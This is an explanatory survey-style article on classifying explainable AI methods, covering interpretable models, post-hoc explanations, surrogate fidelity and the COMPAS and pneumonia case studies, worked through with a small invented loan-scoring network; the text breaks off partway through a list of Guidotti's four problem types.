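# Classifying explainable AI methods: interpretable models, post-hoc methods and testing

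## What the classifications sort

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason in a formal language so that a person could follow them. The expert systems that came out of this approach lost popularity in the 1990s because experts' knowledge, much of it implicit, was hard to build in. Neural networks, which learn from examples, are powerful but much harder to understand.

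Methods for explaining such networks have multiplied, and so have the surveys that classify them. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 of these surveys. The surveys share no settled vocabulary. Lipton wrote in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that the term "interpretability" has "no agreed upon meaning". Innani, You and colleagues found in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) that people still used "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability" interchangeably.

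### Models, black boxes and explanations

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this function from the procedure that produces it, called the learner. The learner takes a dataset of past cases, each with a list of features (such as income or age) and a known outcome. It returns a predictor b, which assigns an output b(x) to any new case x. Training means running the learner, and a trained model is the predictor it returns.

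A tiny invented network can stand for the rest. It scores loan applications from two features, income x1 and debt x2, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", replaces a negative number by 0 and leaves any other number as it is. The lender approves every application that scores above 0.5. Two people apply:

- Applicant A has income 0.6 and debt 0.4. The score is ReLU(1.2 − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − 0.6) = ReLU(0.8) − ReLU(−0.2) = 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, and the lender approves the loan.
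- Applicant B has income 0.8 and debt 1.0. The score is ReLU(1.6 − 1.0) − ReLU(1.0 − 0.8) = ReLU(0.6) − ReLU(0.2) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the lender refuses.

Anyone can check these two scores by hand. Nobody can do the same for a network with millions of units, and the seller of a commercial model may keep the formula secret. Either obstacle makes a model a black box. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as a model whose internals the observer either does not know or knows but cannot understand. Guidotti and colleagues give COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will reoffend, as an example of secrecy, because its vendor, Northpointe, does not disclose how it works. Disclosing a formula would end the secrecy but would not make a large model easier to understand. The loan network's formula is short, but the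 network is a black box to applicant B as long as the lender withholds it.

Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Its example is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. The generator will produce convincing sentences about a model's decision, but nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind it. A judge who reads such a sentence beside a prediction of reoffending may assume it describes how the model reached the prediction,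 and Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a setting.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying the model's computation, so the two will differ on some inputs. Users need to know how much they differ, and on which tasks or inputs. This is hard to measure, and researchers rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

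### Why people want explanations

Applicant B may want to contest the refusal. In a real case in Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the customer can demand a description of the procedure actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data went into the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but the court thinks it may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

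The EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions, unless other EU law already grants that right. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives the wording as of July 2026. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly told lenders in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that they owed refused applicants specific reasons, however complex the algorithm. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's library record, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The withdrawal did not repeal the statute that the guidance interpreted.

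Developers want explanations to help them find faults. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies, that labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. Testing it on similar photographs would not have exposed the fault, because they would have contained snow too. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about fairness metrics, which measure only the attributes that somebody thought to record. It cites a hospital whose hiring filter accepted only candidates with programming experience, when the job was to enter patient data into a computer. No standard metric covers a fault so specific. However, human investigators found this one, so the case supports the need for explanations more than any particular method of producing them.

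A regulator or buyer deciding whether to approve a system may not be able to rely on tests alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observe that a system for a complex task is almost never completely testable, because no one can list every situation in which it may fail. If people can see the grounds for the system's decisions, they can at least judge whether those grounds are sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations unnecessary where errors have no serious consequences or where long use has shown that the system works. Postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, for example, run without them.

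Medical opinion is divided on this point. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts, convened by the oncology society ESMO, rated sound reference data, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, and explainability as only recommended. On that view, a reproducible tool that has passed clinical trials can be used without an explanation of every prediction. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that explainability is not always strictly required but contributes strongly to trust, especially in early adoption and high-stakes decisions.

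Finally, scientists want to learn from the data. According to Madsen and colleagues, drug researchers commonly ask which regions of a genomic sequence matter most to a model's prediction, for instance that the sequence will produce a protein. The answer describes the model and proves nothing about biology, but it gives the laboratory a hypothesis to test. If the hypothesis is wrong, the laboratory wastes an experiment, whereas a wrong explanation in the Austrian case would have deprived the customer of the means to challenge the refusal.

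### Four questions about a model

The work that these needs have prompted falls into four kinds, and each starts from a question of its own.

| Kind of work | Question | What researchers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically interpretable models | Can I follow the model itself? | The structure of the model |
| Post-hoc methods | Why did this finished model do that? | A trained model, through its outputs or its internals |
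| Safety testing | Does the model behave acceptably? | The behaviour of the model |
| Experimental verification | Is the explanation true and useful? | The explanation |

An intrinsically interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it decides. Guidotti and colleagues count decision trees, if-then rules and linear models (weighted sums of the features) among the recognised types, but a model of one of these types may still be hard to follow. Schwalbe and Finzel add that its structure must not be too complex for the person trying to understand it, and Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that its proponents have yet to prove in each case. Jacovi and Goldberg give attention as a warning example. Attention is a component of some language-processing networks that weights the pieces of the input, and researchers read the weights as a built-in list of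 the words that mattered. According to Madsen and colleagues, this reading went wrong because, in the classic designs, another part of the network, itself a black box, processes the words before the weights apply and can mix or move information between them. A high weight at one word's position may therefore belong to information from another word.

A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained, without changing it. Demand for these methods comes largely from companies, which, according to Madsen and colleagues, prefer off-the-shelf general-purpose models and think about interpretability later. Applicant B also needs an explanation after the fact, because the network has already produced its score.

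Safety testing can check a model's behavior without explaining it. The tester either runs the model on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, or tries to prove mathematically that the model meets a stated property for every input in a given set, which is called formal verification. For example, a lender might want to know whether more debt could ever raise an applicant's score.

Experimental verification tests whether an explanation is true to the model or useful to people. Innani and colleagues call the first property "causal validity" and the second "causability". If a heatmap marks one region of a tissue image as the reason for a cancer diagnosis, a researcher can test the explanation against the model by covering that region and seeing whether the prediction changes. A pathologist can judge whether the region shows anything medically significant, which tests the explanation against expert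 knowledge.

An explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and perform better at their task, even though the highlights would never accurately show what the model had used.

"Testing" can therefore mean testing the model or testing the explanation, and a good result for one does not show whether the other is good. An explanation that points to the snow in the wolf photographs is faithful, but the classifier it describes is bad. A sound classifier can also come with a false explanation. The difference is easy to miss because words such as "robustness" are used for both. A model is robust if its performance holds up when the input varies, but Jacovi and Goldberg report that the word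 is also used for explanations that stay the same under small changes to the input. To interpret a claim of robustness, a reader has to know what the experimenters varied and what they measured.

Developers now judge models by "behavioral snapshots" such as benchmark accuracy. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a model's mechanism could also help evaluate it, by revealing faults that a snapshot misses. They require claims about the mechanism to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses them this way.

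### Stage, scope and applicability

Surveys of explanation methods describe each method by its position on a few axes. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a unifying framework, lists three in common use.

Stage refers to when the explanation enters, either before training, when a designer chooses a model that people can follow, or after training, when someone applies a post-hoc method to the trained model. A technique's stage depends on its role, not its form. A decision tree that decides on loans is an intrinsically interpretable model, but the same tree fitted to imitate a neural network that makes those decisions is a surrogate model, and its use is post-hoc. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws the same line, excluding trees that serve as the predictor and including trees that stand in for a black box. The difference matters in practice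 because a person who reads a surrogate correctly understands the network only as far as the imitation is good.

Explanations can be classified by scope. A local explanation concerns one output and might answer "Why did the network refuse B?", while a global explanation concerns the whole model and might answer "How does the network treat income and debt in general?" Doshi-Velez and Kim connect the choice to the explanation's purpose: justifying a particular decision, such as a rejected loan, requires a local explanation, while scientific understanding and the search for bias may call for a global one. Some fields use intermediate levels, such as the regional level that Innani and colleagues add for pathology, between the single case and the model's behaviour across a whole population.

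Applicability concerns what a method requires of the model. A model-agnostic method only needs to feed in inputs and read the outputs, so it works on any model, including one whose vendor discloses nothing. A model-specific method needs a certain kind of model or access to its internals, such as its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input changes). Schwalbe and Finzel also recognise hybrid methods, which use some of a network's intermediate results without requiring the full architecture.

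A method's position on one of the three axes can fix its position on another, although Innani and colleagues call the axes independent. Schwalbe and Finzel point out that transparent models are always model-specific, because their interpretability comes from the special form of the model. No method can therefore be both intrinsic and model-agnostic, and only post-hoc methods can be either model-specific or model-agnostic. Most methods in Innani and colleagues' own field are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

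## Lipton's division between transparent models and post-hoc explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton sorts the ways people claim to interpret models by the question each one answers. Transparency answers "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation answers "what else can the model tell me?" Later surveys call his transparent models intrinsically interpretable. He adds that the division is "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to establish how much individual parameters matter, which is a question about how the model works.

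### Three levels of transparency

Lipton distinguishes levels of transparency by what a person has to understand: the whole model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A person must be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. The loan network meets this standard, as the hand calculations for applicants A and B showed. A linear model with 5,000 inputs fails it because nobody can hold the whole model in mind, even though each step is simple. One prediction requires 5,000 multiplications, which alone would take almost 14 hours at ten seconds each.

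Decision trees can fail differently, because a person may be able to follow each prediction but not the whole model. Each case passes through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the output. A tree 20 questions deep can have 1,048,576 leaves. A loan officer could trace one applicant's path by answering 20 questions, but could not survey the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may depend either on the size of the model or on the work needed for a single prediction. He concludes that no linear model, rule list or tree is interpretable merely because of its type, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

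Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model for the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fail this test, even if they are small. If the lender replaced income and debt with two unnamed composite scores, someone could still calculate the loan network's output by hand but wouldn't know what the calculation meant. Lipton also warns against trusting readable weights too quickly. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

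Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, is a property of the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead uses the term for the procedure by which a model produces an output. The k-nearest-neighbours method qualifies under this definition because its procedure is clear. It finds the known cases most like the new one and gives it their most common class.

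Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. If the lender had obtained the loan network by ordinary neural network training, a person could simulate the network by hand and still have no guarantee about the training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, instead treats the levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

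### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton lists text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example as common post-hoc approaches.

A text explanation usually comes from a second model trained to put the first model's decisions into words. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and another turns the first model's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. The developers trained the second model on explanations from human players, so its sentences may be plausible without being faithful. Another system, by McAuley and Leskovec, learns product ratings and review topics together. The most typical words of a topic can then explain why a product suits a particular user.

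Visualisation gives a picture of what a model has learned. A technique called t-SNE draws a map that places inputs close together if the network represents them similarly. Mordvintsev and colleagues gradually altered images to make chosen units in an image classifier respond more strongly. Dog faces appeared throughout the pictures, probably because the training set contained so many images of animals.

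Local explanations describe what the model depends on near one input. A saliency map, for example, uses the gradient to mark the pixels that would most affect the output if changed. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one case, is also a local explanation method.

In explanation by example, the researcher looks for known cases whose representations in the network's hidden layers are most similar to that of the case being explained. A doctor might learn that the model classified a tumour as malignant because it resembled certain earlier tumours. Doctors similarly refer to case studies to justify treatment plans.

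Lipton's list of post-hoc explanations has no single criterion. Text, pictures and examples are forms of explanation, whereas "local" describes an explanation's scope. A saliency map is both a picture and a local explanation, and Lipton classifies it as a local explanation. His levels of transparency work better as a classification because each concerns a different thing to understand.

A developer can use post-hoc methods to explain an opaque model without giving up predictive performance. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since they explain their decisions without revealing how their brains work. He also notes that admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these words disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that a developer who optimises explanations to satisfy their audience could mislead people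 in the same way, even unintentionally.

### How designers build readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known advocate of models that need no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with known facts about the domain. A lender might require, for instance, that an applicant's score never rises when their debt rises. For tables of meaningful features, the model is usually constrained to be sparse, with few terms, because people can handle only about seven things at once.

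A sparse linear score adds up a few whole-number points. Doctors have long drawn up such scores by hand, but RiskSLIM learns them from data. It chooses points between −10 and 10 that minimise the average prediction loss plus a penalty λ for every feature with non-zero points. Rudin shows a five-line score for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Prior arrests and being young add points, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 to 50.0% and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

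Decision trees and rule lists consist of logical conditions. A rule list is a chain of "if … then …, else if …" statements in which the first condition that fits decides the case. Standard algorithms add conditions one at a time, taking the best available at each step, and Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Optimal methods search for the model that minimises

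share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the CORELS algorithm uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking them. On the criminal records discussed below, it found a provably optimal list in under a minute.

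A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds the results:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and fⱼ is the curve for feature xⱼ. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the terms can add up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A linear model is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. A person can understand the part age plays in a GAM by looking only at the curve for age.

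Such a model misses interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In the loan network, for example, a small increase in debt lowers applicant A's score by the same amount but lowers applicant B's by twice that amount, because B's debt exceeds B's income. A GA²M extends the GAM with terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features, and a reader can inspect each term as a heat map. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a common implementation that builds every curve from many small trees. The extra terms make the model harder to read. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) points out that a feature's own contribution can change when pair terms are added, so its curve no longer shows the feature's full effect.

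Individual pixels have no meaning, so these designs do not suit images. Prototype networks, by Chen, Li and colleagues, add a layer at the end of an image classifier. During training, this layer learns prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, such as the head or feathers of a blue jay. The network then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble these prototypes and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The explanation consists of the prototypes and their weights.

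A concept bottleneck model divides a network into two parts. The first predicts concepts that people have named in advance, such as wing colour, and the second predicts the class from those concept values alone. A user can read the values, correct a wrong one and see how the output changes. The designers need training data labelled with the concepts, and the first part is still an ordinary neural network.

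### Asthma in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project in the United States compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

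The team nevertheless rejected the networks. A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide on admission might have sent those patients home. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

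Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a GA²M. They had records of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and trained the models on 9,847 of them. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the AUC of each method on patients outside its training data.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
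|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees added in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models match or beat the tree-based black boxes, but the comparison leaves out neural networks. Caruana and colleagues report that the old networks beat logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than the GA²M's lead of 0.014.

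The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and each adds to or subtracts from a patient's log odds of dying. A patient at the baseline has a log odds of about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. At age 86 the age curve adds 0.35, which raises the risk of an otherwise average patient to nearly 14%. The asthma term was negative, as the old rule would suggest. A doctor can repair it by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were negative too, perhaps for the same reason. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers believe the 1990s network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

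The pattern was visible in the readable model, but recognising it as a fault required medical knowledge. Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) notes in his lecture slides that the original model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally receive. The model needs repair before it is used to guide treatment.

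The readmission model is too large for anyone to simulate. The data contained 3,956 features for each patient, and the model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms by their effect on one patient and read those at the top. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, and the four largest terms all counted earlier stays, of which there were 40 in total and 19 in the past year. Each term still has a meaning, which makes the model decomposable in Lipton's sense. But a reader who looks at six terms out of thousands sees only a selection, much like the reader of a local post-hoc explanation, although here the selected terms are exact.

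### Three rules beside COMPAS

COMPAS, the secret risk score for offenders, uses more than 130 factors. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a rule list that fits into a few lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
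- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS in a tenfold test, each time learning a list from nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviation across the ten parts was almost two percentage points for both. Both methods also had higher rates of true and false positives for black people than for white people. The rule lists had this disparity even though their rules can be read and do not include race.

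The result gives a hospital or a court a strong reason to ask what a secret and expensive score adds. It is weaker evidence that simple models can match complex ones. Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine learning algorithm, and that according to its documentation it would be interpretable if the vendor disclosed it. The rule lists were also trained on other defendants in the same dataset, while COMPAS was used as supplied.

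### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin wants interpretable models to be used for high-stakes decisions, and she thinks post-hoc explanation prolongs bad practice. Part of her argument is that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would be equal to the model, making the black box unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a person in the other 10% gets a false account and has no way of knowing it.

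A surrogate model with high fidelity to the original's outputs can still misrepresent how the original produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the linear model's predictions and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate may use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS uses only age and criminal history.

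This reasoning applies to explanations that stand in for the model, and Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that should replicate most of the black box's behaviour. A saliency map is not meant to do that, and can give the gradients correctly while leaving out almost everything else. Rudin objects that such explanations are too incomplete to be useful. In her example, an image classifier's saliency map for "Siberian husky" looks practically the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it.

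She also objects on practical grounds. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and judges who cannot see how the score is calculated may not know that they have to factor this in themselves. Complicated inputs also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, and an error can affect a person's bail.

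Rudin denies that black boxes are generally much more accurate than interpretable models, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, her team found that different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes on the contest data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

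Rudin gives a reason to expect more such cases. Finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this set of models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a model that people can follow. She presents this as a theory that still needs support, and it doesn't guarantee that the interpretable model will be easy to find.

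Critics reply on grounds of accuracy, cost and availability. Lipton had already questioned how the models are compared. In his own medical study, linear models approached the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily engineered inputs, which made the linear models less decomposable. On this view, part of the complexity moves from the model into data preparation, where nobody counts it. He also warned that choosing a model doctors trust might mean giving up one that would improve health care.

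Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort to build, because they require domain expertise and solutions to hard optimisation problems, and that many organisations have no staff with the right training. She thinks the effort is worthwhile where a flawed model would do serious harm. Madsen and colleagues consider the shortage of expertise decisive in practice. Insurers and lenders that cannot develop a custom interpretable model must choose between ready-made neural networks and basic interpretable models, such as decision trees, which Madsen and colleagues call uncompetitive.

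Sellers have little reason to change this, because few customers would pay for each use of a rule list that they could copy onto a card. Rudin therefore proposes a legal ban on deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. People could then at least measure the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in each case, without first settling whether it exists.

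### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The claim that simple models predict almost as well as complex ones has a long history. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Recent comparisons use stronger models of both kinds.

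*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a test on 40 datasets. EBMs had a mean AUC of 0.9188 and the best average rank, 2.75, compared with 2.80 for LightGBM and 3.20 for XGBoost, two popular boosted-tree systems. The EBMs' lead came from the synthetic datasets, since LightGBM had a slightly higher mean AUC on the 24 real-world ones, 0.9094 against 0.9080.

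The same test shows a trade-off between simplicity and performance within the class of interpretable models. The study's own designs, which limit complexity, scored on average 0.006 to 0.014 AUC below the three leaders. The EBMs that matched the black boxes had an average complexity of 3,273 on the study's scale. They are decomposable, but too complex for a person to simulate. A lender who wants a model that fits on one page would therefore still give up some performance, though only a little on these data.

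Additive models do not always match XGBoost's accuracy. Plain GAMs trailed it in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), which introduces CALM, an additive model in which the curve for one feature can change with the values of others. CALM narrowed the gap by a median of 37% when predicting quantities and 31% when predicting classes, and it equalled or beat XGBoost on nine of 24 datasets. Developers can make CALM more accurate by allowing more conditions, but this adds curves to read.

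Boosted trees are also no longer the best black-box models for tabular data. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark with 51 datasets, found that neural networks performed best when several versions of each were combined. On small datasets, the best models were tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on a vast number of tables and then applied to a new one without further training. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) rank their own foundation model 11th of 99 methods on this benchmark. Its rating implies that it would beat an ordinary random forest on about 98% of datasets. These ratings are based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so the gain in accuracy may be slight. Still, an EBM that matches XGBoost may not match the strongest models of 2026.

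Interpretable models also differ widely. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting classes on 216 real datasets. They labelled each method with one of Lipton's levels and limited trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. For quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly outperformed linear models. For classes, the methods performed so similarly that no stable ranking emerged. Methods that force a model to be small took much longer to train, and Billa and colleagues call this extra time an "interpretability tax". The longer training times support Rudin's point that the effort goes into building the model, though computing time is probably cheaper than the expertise that Madsen and colleagues find missing.

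The case for interpretable models is weaker for images and text. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, while additive models stay competitive on tabular data, especially small datasets. Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. She offers the prototype network as an alternative and reports that it is about as accurate as the black box its designers derived it from. That result supports her claim only if prototype networks are interpretable, and the history of attention weights is a reason to check whether they are.

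### Attention weights and the promise of design

Rudin says that interpretable models provide their own explanations, "which are faithful to what the model actually computes". Attention seemed to bring this benefit to neural networks for language. In the classic design, the network turns a sentence of n words into n internal representations h₁ to hₙ, and attention combines them into a weighted sum:

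c = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

The rest of the network uses c. The weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. From 2019, Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and several other teams disputed that these weights gave faithful explanations.

Despite the criticism, Madsen and colleagues accept that attention is interpretable in itself, because it is a weighted sum and each weight gives the share of one representation. But the representations come from a recurrent network, which reads the sentence in order and carries information forward, so they already mix the words. If a network reads "not good" and gives the second position a weight of 0.9, the weight is correct, but it cannot show whether the network relied on "good", "not" or the combination.

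Madsen and colleagues find the same weakness in neural module networks, which answer a question by running a chain of small networks with names such as "find", "filter" and "find-max-num". The chain is readable, but each network in it is a black box, and nothing guarantees that the one called "filter" actually filters.

The designers of these systems constrained only part of the model, so the guarantee covers only that part. In a rule list, a small tree or an additive model, the readable structure covers the entire path from input to output, so Rudin's claim holds. In a prototype network, the weighted sum of similarities determines the predicted species, as she says, but what counts as similar depends on an ordinary deep network. A user who sees that the bird's head resembles a stored sparrow's head does not learn whether the network compared shape, colour or background blur. Concept bottleneck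 models likewise do not show how the network gets from pixels to concepts.

### One rule in two roles

If a reader can follow every step a model takes from input to output, those steps faithfully explain that model, but not necessarily anything else. In the loan example, a simple rule might approve an applicant if 2·x1 − x2 is above 0.5, where x1 is income and x2 is debt. Anyone can simulate this rule, and each part has a plain meaning. Income counts in the applicant's favour, debt counts against, and income has twice the weight.

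For applicant A, the rule gives 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, the same score as the network, and both lead to approval. For applicant B, the rule gives 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, which also means approval, but the network's score is 0.4 and the lender refuses the loan. The scores differ because the rule lacks the network's second term, ReLU(x2 − x1), which lowers the score only when debt exceeds income.

If the lender replaces the network with this rule, the rule is an intrinsically interpretable model. B receives the loan because 2 × 0.8 − 1.0 = 0.6, which is above 0.5, and this calculation is the full and exact reason for the decision. The rule is instead a surrogate if the lender keeps the network and uses the rule to explain it. In that role, it cannot explain why the network refused B, because the rule would have approved the loan.

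High overall fidelity would not protect B. If applicants were spread evenly over all combinations of income and debt, the rule and the network would disagree on only one in 48, so the surrogate's fidelity would be about 98%. But all the disagreements fall in a narrow band where debt exceeds income by a certain margin. The rule approves every applicant in that band and the network refuses them, so they would have reason to ask for an explanation.

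Engineers also use readable models in this second role. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) describes trees that imitate a deep network trained to perform docking and have a linear formula in each leaf. In Lipton's terms, the trees are always decomposable, and simulatable if they are not too deep, but the network they imitate is neither.

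## How Guidotti and Arrieta divide the post-hoc methods

A lender can use the rule "approve if 2·x1 − x2 is above 0.5" to decide on loans, or to explain a network that decides on them. Guidotti and colleagues treat these uses as solutions to two different problems, and they classify explanation methods by the problem each one solves. Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, instead classify methods by the models they work on and the form of explanation they produce.

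### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues first separate the design of explainable models from reverse engineering, which means trying to reconstruct an explanation for an existing black box. They divide reverse engineering into three problems, so with model design there are four in all. In the definitions, b is the black box, D is a dataset of cases with their outcomes and M is the method.

- Model explanation: M(b, D) = c_g. The method returns a global predictor c_g that imitates the whole black box. A function ε_g must then turn this predictor into a set of explanations E that people can understand, so ε_g(c_g) = E.
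- Outcome explanation: M(b, D) = c_l. The method returns a local predictor c_l, and a function ε_l uses it to explain the output for a single case x, so ε_l(b, c_l, x) = e.
- Inspection: M(b, D) = v. The method returns a picture or text v that shows how the black box behaves. It does not have to return a predictor.
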